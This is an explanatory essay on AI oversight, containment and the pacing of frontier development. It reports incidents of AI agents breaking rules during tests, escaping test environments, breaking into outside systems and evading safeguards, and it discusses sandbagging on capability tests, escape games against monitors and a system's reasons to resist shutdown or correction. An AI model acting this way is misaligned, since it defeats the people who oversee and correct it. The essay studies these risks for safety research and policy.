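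The experiment also shows the limits of this approach, since someone had already identified each failure and built tests for it. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, the agents could make only one attempt in the time they now make 144, so Chen and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly than capability. Monitoring caught the agents breaking the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but the monitor that confirmed these cases was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

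### Judging which research is worth doing

AI is much less impressive at choosing between research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. AI models then tried to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

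Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because the test has so few pairs, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models, but it provides little evidence that research judgement improves automatically as models become more capable.

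People are better than AI at this task, but they are not reliable at it either. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to pairs where they were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 AI-written proposals across four research fields. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches those researchers later pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below real papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in chance of success. Reviewers short of time tend to rely on presentation, so they could overlook how much less likely these proposals are to succeed.

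### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or safety training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring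 was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but removed nothing.

A finding of low risk gives little reassurance if the method used might miss a high risk. In a hypothetical example, a method gives a low-risk result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that estimate only to about 14% after a low-risk result.

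Safety that depends on limited capability is also the first kind that fast progress removes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, METR's verdict on the July models provides little evidence about the following year's models.

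### What AI help can speed up

AI already helps with oversight tasks that have a clear target, such as searching transcripts for a known kind of incident, running tests and reducing the failures those tests measure. AI can do more of this work with more computing power, so the work can grow along with the systems it checks.

People still have to decide what to test for, whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in real use, how strong overlapping pieces of evidence are when combined, and whether to go ahead. Suppose 60 days of the 90-day review are spent gathering evidence and 30 making these judgements. Even if AI gathered the evidence instantly, the review would still take 30 days. At ten times the old pace, as much progress would happen in those 30 days as used to happen in 300.

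Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to hand some of the judgement to AI safely. Developers could train AI on judgements that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to ones they can't, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, because nobody can yet predict how far the skill would carry over, and checking the parts separately does not show whether they all depend on the same mistake. For now, development can get ahead of these judgements unless companies hold it back until the judgements are made.

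## Whether people can control systems far more capable than themselves

People might fail to control a system that understands the review process better than they do, even if they had unlimited time for every review. I. J. Good raised this problem in the passage that introduced the intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

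Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it, so they would need a docile machine to learn how to keep it docile. This requirement is less circular if people can check advice they could not have thought of themselves, as they often can with a mathematical proof.

Good later lost confidence. His 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to the filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in a 1998 biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would leave people unable to stop the machines from taking over.

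### Locking the system in

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". In his example, the machine thinks a million times faster than the people confining it, so if they took five minutes to consider a request, it would have more than nine years to plan the next one. Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". He thought a qualitatively better mind would be profoundly different from a faster one, and argued that speeding up a dog's mind would not produce human insights.

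Time to think would not by itself let a completely isolated AI escape, but nobody would build an AI just to keep it completely isolated. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues point out in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that the most secure box could make the AI useless. One compromise they mention is to allow only yes-or-no answers. Even then, twenty answers are enough to pick out one plan from a million, so the system could have a lot of influence over anyone who acted on those answers.

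AI systems can already escape the software environments meant to contain them. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of its test environment, although its general abilities were far from superhuman.

Vinge also doubted that developers could build rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This holds only where buyers value raw ability above reliability, as an army at war might but a hospital probably would not.

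### A proof that no perfect safety test exists

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible even in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

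The proof about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and its input, it correctly determines whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that first runs *T*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if *T* finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
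4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. Since *T* could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists.

Suppose *T* searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one. The new program is harmless only if the conjecture is true, so the checker would have to settle that conjecture and every other one of the same kind.

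Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program, and that the outside world could present it with any input. Containing such a system would then require the checker that cannot exist.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is sound, but it supports much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers need to know about the particular programs they build. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil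 and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but others can often follow people's reasons for choosing what to work out.

Research on very small programs supports both sides. An earlier version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) mentions about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which shows that people can solve particular cases without a general method. But the difficulty rises quickly. One six-state program runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops, so nobody could learn that it stops by running it.

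The theorem also rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. Developers could use a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless. It would block many harmless programs too, which would make it less useful but no less safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

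They doubt that restricting the programs would help with superintelligence, because a system meant to fight epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world. That is a serious practical difficulty. CSER agrees that a system may be predictable in principle and still have consequences nobody foresees.

### Proofs about software and proofs about aims

Restricting software to programs whose properties people can prove became much more practical in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This kind of proof, called formal verification, used to take experts years of work.

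Ordinary testing checks whether a program crashes on a sample of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes at the entry points tested. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that such methods worked only for highly restricted classes of programs, but that limit has since loosened considerably.

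However, the properties remain narrow. Claude proved that the programs would exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, in a simplified model of a computer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, which is the exact statement of what the program should do. As proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but their reasoning is sound.

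Nobody knows how to write a specification that covers a trained model's aims. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and engineers could prove that it multiplies them correctly and never crashes. But that proof would hold whether the parameters loaded into the program made the model helpful or malicious. To prove that a model does not intend to deceive, someone would first have to define exactly which patterns among its billions of parameters amount to that intention.

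Proofs could still strengthen the isolation around a model by ruling out bugs that it might exploit. They would not have prevented the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. In those cases, a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, so a proof that assumed no connection would not have applied.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He writes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody has shown that the problem of controlling AI is solvable. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually.

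Yampolskiy regards confining an AI or giving it an off switch as a temporary measure at best. Perfect obedience would not be safe either, because people give ambiguous and contradictory orders. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but not for completely safe AI, and that this is not enough because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

That last step is the weakest, because showing that control can never be perfect does not show how large the remaining risk is. Nobody can make a nuclear reactor completely safe, so US regulators set a numerical target, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. A 1% chance of catastrophe is far better than a 50% chance, even if both are unacceptable.

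Yampolskiy himself also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe superintelligence impossible rules out every design anyone could ever think of, so a single working design would refute the claim. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem had a solution but that nobody would find it in time. This is a more plausible reason to worry than strict impossibility, and it depends on how much time people have.

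The demand for proof is also unusual, since nobody proved that powered flight was possible before building an aeroplane. But a failed aeroplane endangered only the people on board or nearby, so Yampolskiy is right to want strong evidence, before anyone builds a superintelligence, that people could control it, even if certainty is too much to ask.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Evidence on whether people can control more capable systems comes from research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may be better than their supervisors at a given task. An encouraging early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on hard tasks than either the model alone or people without help. The model made mistakes,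 but it was not working against its users.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied what happens when the stronger system is an opponent. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's votes.

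| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
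| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The last column shows estimates from the fitted lines for a Houdini 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates, but it is barely better than chance because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

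The four games differ in ways that could help developers design oversight. In the debates, more capable debaters were no harder to judge, because each had an opponent who could expose false claims. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Reviewers were no less likely to catch a working flaw when a more capable model had written it. This is mildly reassuring, although the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

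The percentages are already for the best possible chain of overseers, like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each approved model helps to check the next. Adding steps helps only if it makes each step much easier.

Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. Under the formula of Engels and colleagues, checking the final system directly succeeds 9% of the time. A two-step chain succeeds 25% of the time and a four-step chain 33%, but a ten-step chain succeeds only 23% of the time because it has more chances to fail. If Houdinis have the advantage at equal ability, using a chain lowers the success rate. With a 100-point advantage for Houdinis and a final system 400 points more capable than the first Guard, direct checking succeeds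 5% of the time and a two-step chain only 2%.

These calculations treat the steps as independent, which is optimistic if the models in a chain share blind spots. In other ways the games may be too pessimistic or unrealistic. The researchers told the models to act as villains, and pretending to escape differs from really escaping. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the chance of controlling a real superintelligence. A more robust lesson is that the result depends heavily on whether the task favours the overseer, which developers can partly choose.

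Engels and colleagues also show how a small risk accumulates, which is the best argument for Yampolskiy's impatience with partial safety. If each new generation of AI brings a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance that people have lost it passes 50% after 69 generations. That takes about 34 years at two generations a year and less than three and a half years at twenty. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total never exceeds 2%.

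### Why a system might resist correction

These problems matter more if a highly capable system has a reason to evade control. The standard argument is that almost any goal would give it one, even without malice or a fear of death. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, because it would then be unlikely to fetch coffee.

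*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), proposes a solution to this problem. The robot's goal in the game is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan would help the person by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own interests will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The robot does not disable its off switch because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

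This result depends on the person making good decisions. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than acting at once when *e* is above 40%. If the robot is 95% sure of its plan, it stops deferring once the person is wrong more than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only while the person makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone. This is a problem for controlling systems far more capable than people, because the reason to defer disappears as the gap in capability grows.

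*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice about whether to let a human switch it off, for any pattern of beliefs and any kind of human irrationality. It shows that the choice depends on beliefs and human error in general, not only under the original paper's assumptions about them, which it calls typically unrealistic.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how problems can arise when a person and an AI system have different information, even if the person reasons perfectly. For example, a household robot might detect a gas leak and start to break a window. The owner, watching through a camera, cannot smell the gas and would sensibly switch the robot off. A robot with the same goals as the owner would do better to ignore the switch. That may be the right choice, but the owner could not tell this robot from one breaking windows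 for a worse reason.

The robot may also eventually learn everything the person's choices can teach it. Asking again would then add nothing, even if the robot were still somewhat unsure. Safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the robot has learned the right lesson, but if its designers taught it to interpret people incorrectly, it could be wrong and refuse correction.

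The proposal also assumes that the robot's goal is already to do what people want. Nobody can yet verify that a trained model has this goal, so the off-switch game is more useful for describing how well-designed systems might behave than for controlling existing ones.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, that people who fear losing control of AI confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans and other social animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce. Machines have no such history, so LeCun and Zador think they would seek power only if someone built them to.

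Engels and colleagues list LeCun among those who consider the chance of losing control of superintelligence negligible. They cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei for an estimate of 10–20% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the view that losing control is the default outcome. These estimates are personal judgements, and their wide range shows how little evidence there is to constrain them.

LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not create ambition, and many very intelligent people have no wish to be in charge. But removing the drive to dominate would not remove the problem, because the coffee robot has no such drive and still keeps itself running, since its task requires it. The evolutionary argument also applies less well to language models. They did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people who did, and they can imitate the rivalry in it.

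The agent that attacked Hugging Face fits the coffee argument better than it fits LeCun's. It showed no sign of seeking power and broke out only to do well on an evaluation. LeCun answers cases like this by saying that developers will give systems more objectives that act as guardrails, and will improve them through experience, as engineers did with jet engines. That approach can work as long as the faults appear in systems that people can still switch off.

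## Ways to slow, steer or stop the process

Many proposals for keeping control of AI aim to give people more time to find and correct faults. Vernor Vinge thought such efforts would fail, because automation is so valuable that a government that bans it merely ensures someone else gets it first.

The objection that slowing down would let a rival overtake assumes that the rival is close behind and will carry on regardless. If the rival is far behind, a country can delay for less time than its lead and still stay ahead. Countries that can check on one another can slow down together. Measures that put a company or country at very little disadvantage avoid the objection, but they may not achieve much.

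The broadest set of proposals comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others. More than 20 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, wrote it in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They consider an explosion far from certain (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*) but warn that people may have little time to act once one begins, so they want governments to prepare now.

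### Information from inside the companies

Chan, Hinton and colleagues want auditors to work inside the leading AI companies. They would also require the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research budgets, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. These measures provide information and hardly slow a company down, so Vinge's objection has little force against them.

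An auditor may find a serious problem but have no power to act on it. Auditors also depend on the company for access and permission to publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

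Companies could also report their generation times (how long one cycle of self-improvement takes), as Ord suggests. But a company could mislead people by reporting its slow pretraining cycle while most of its progress came from faster cycles, such as reinforcement learning. To prevent this, companies would have to report the time for each type of cycle separately, along with how much each cycle improved the model.

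Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should first disclose what they use their chips for, and that auditors should check the figures. Nearly every limit on the speed of AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on this, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company's promise not to use its newest model for research gives little assurance if a tenth of its chips are unaccounted for.

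### Speed limits

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice. Chan, Hinton and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The most literal version would cap how many points a company's best model could gain each year on a measure such as Epoch's index, where the recent pace has been about 15 points a year.

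Such a cap would work only as well as the measure it relies on. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could often expose this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The cap also takes effect late, because nobody can test a model until the company has built it.

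Amodei prefers a waiting period to lengthen the time between generations of models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. If every improvement had to pass through a new model, this would rule out growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, because each round of improvement would take at least that long.

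A fixed wait matters more as the loop gets faster. Adding 14 days lengthens a 90-day cycle by only 16% but more than doubles a 10-day cycle. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and restrains it most when people have the least time to react. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its own version, which would allow AI research only with models at least nine months old. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should not mind the rule much, because they expect it to have little effect.

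A waiting period could fail if a company improved its model in many steps, each too small to count as a new model. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and human researchers and older models could carry on as before.

A compute cap limits how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their compute for research into more capable AI. In its hypothetical example of a company today, that share is 64%, and only 19% of compute serves customers. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and would require companies to publish the code and results of the safety research.

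The publication rule exists because regulators can't reliably tell safety research from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would have to publish it, giving it to competitors. But researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their published safety research, and would then be studying the safety of outdated systems. Companies could also get around the cap by selling compute to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buying the data back. The project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data.

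*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of METR's time horizon, raising its doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. But the paper's model assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments on more chips, so it excludes an explosion driven by software alone, the case in which limiting the speed of progress would matter most.

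elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour using both kinds of limit, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect later.

Companies might also be able to reduce the risk without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two sources of chips for safety research: those serving customers and those used for capability research. In the model, moving customer compute to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by no more than one further percentage point. These results depend on how much safety a given amount of compute buys, which nobody has measured, and they are probably too optimistic because safety research also needs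 human judgement.

### Conditions for continuing

Chan, Hinton and colleagues also want concrete safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues developing or deploying its models. This would give companies an incentive to make their systems demonstrably safe, because that would be the quickest way forward.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives two reasons why safety-case-based pacing might not work. First, stopping only when a model looks dangerous leaves little margin for error, and it does nothing about research that thieves could steal and misuse in the meantime. Second, nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the models. A company could then carry on as before with official approval.

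AI is also far from the safety standards of other industries. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project imagines a ceiling of about 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that ceiling would create a total risk of 40% in about 17 months. US aviation rules, by contrast, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The project proposes such a high ceiling only because it assumes a 75% risk at full speed and doubts that the United States could get much below 40% by acting alone.

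The September paper's narrower measures apply to particular experiments. Companies would run risky research on isolated networks, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down. This gives up much less than slowing everything, but somebody has to notice the problem in time, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins. The person responsible for shutting down the research may also work for a company that loses money whenever that happens.

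### What companies have tried

AI companies have already slowed some of their work. Axios reports that after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model evaded its safeguards and reached the internet (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

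On November 30, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced the company's latest slowdown, which did not follow an accident. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

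As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry, which suggests how much a company fears slowing down alone.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several of these measures would delay AI progress. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

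| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

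All of these figures are rough, and those in the first three rows are medians. The six-week delay has such a small effect mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. If final training runs take only about a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the delay does not affect most of the work, and researchers can use the idle chips for experiments. The postponed model will also benefit from discoveries made in the meantime. If efficiency triples each year, the same chips achieve about 13% more after six weeks. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but the true figure would still be far less than six weeks.

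The pause could still have been useful even if it caused a delay of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic wanted a safer model that would be harder to steal, and the estimate doesn't measure either. But outsiders can't tell how much of a pause it was. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Audited figures for chip use would help answer that.

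### The law in December 2026

The main American rules for leading AI companies provide information but do not limit the pace of research. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

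State laws are binding but mild. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

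Congress could override these laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees for the most advanced models. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only a weak reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for damage far greater than its own value.

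*We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a well-chosen forum because it includes both the United States and China, but the proposal is still a list of principles with no enforcement mechanism.

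Chip export rules affect how fast American companies' rivals can develop AI. Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A longer American lead could make it easier for American companies to slow down safely, but it could also give them more room to race one another.

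Those companies may also be breaking the law if they agree to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination that would make slowing down less of a disadvantage for each company. A legal limit on the pace of development would not require such an agreement.

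### Lost benefits and sudden catch-up

Slower progress would delay medical treatments and other benefits as well as dangers. Suppose, very generously, that AI will eventually prevent all deaths, and that a one-year slowdown postpones this by a year. About 60 million more people would then die. If the slowdown also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 1% of eight billion people on average, or 80 million lives, without counting future generations. A slowdown can therefore be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly, but it would do only harm if companies and governments wasted the extra year and the risk stayed the same.

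People would also keep the AI they already have. A compute cap would leave more chips for customers, and wider use of existing models would partly make up for slower research.

Progress could also catch up suddenly when the restrictions ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the restrictions end abruptly and companies can quickly get back to where they would have been. For example, if a government froze the size of training runs for a year while the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, companies could use all those chips at once when the freeze ended. By the rule that ten times the compute adds 15 points on Epoch's index, they would gain about eight points in one step, about three times the recent gain between models released two months apart. A government could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually, if it still had the political support to do so.

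### Power over the pace

Anyone with the authority to slow AI down would have a lot of power. A contributor to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* prefers competition to rule by committee, and argues that a pause probably wouldn't last and would create destructive incentives. Governments could also use safety reviews to punish companies they disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and sees it as a reason to prefer compute caps, which apply the same percentage to everyone.

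Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is a good reason to insist on limits that outsiders can check, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

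Racing ahead can also concentrate power. Chan, Hinton and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and weaken the checks on whoever held it. A regulator with limited powers, subject to courts and elections, seems less dangerous than that, but an emergency agency that controlled every large data centre might not be.

### Rivals who continue

Vinge's objection is strongest when applied to countries. A commentary from the National University of Singapore calls a pause structurally unlikely because rivalry between the United States and China makes compliance "strategically irrational for either party". Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

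Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American lead should be measured in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and the better AI gets at research, the more research those chips can do. A country with that lead could therefore slow down and later speed up again faster than its rival. Parrack also considers a weakness in this argument, which is that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If three companies shared the American total equally, each would have only about three times as much compute as a single Chinese project.

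If the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would also slow somewhat, according to the AI Futures Project, because those companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. But Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If both are right, no country can slow down for long enough on its own.

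An international agreement could remove that limit, since neither side would have to fear that the other was racing ahead. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a time. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. The two countries have taken a much smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

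Either side could break an agreement by training models in secret. Chan, Hinton and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of verifying an agreement before they need one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that the best opportunity for verification comes from frontier AI's need for enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors can look for large data centres and track who buys the chips.

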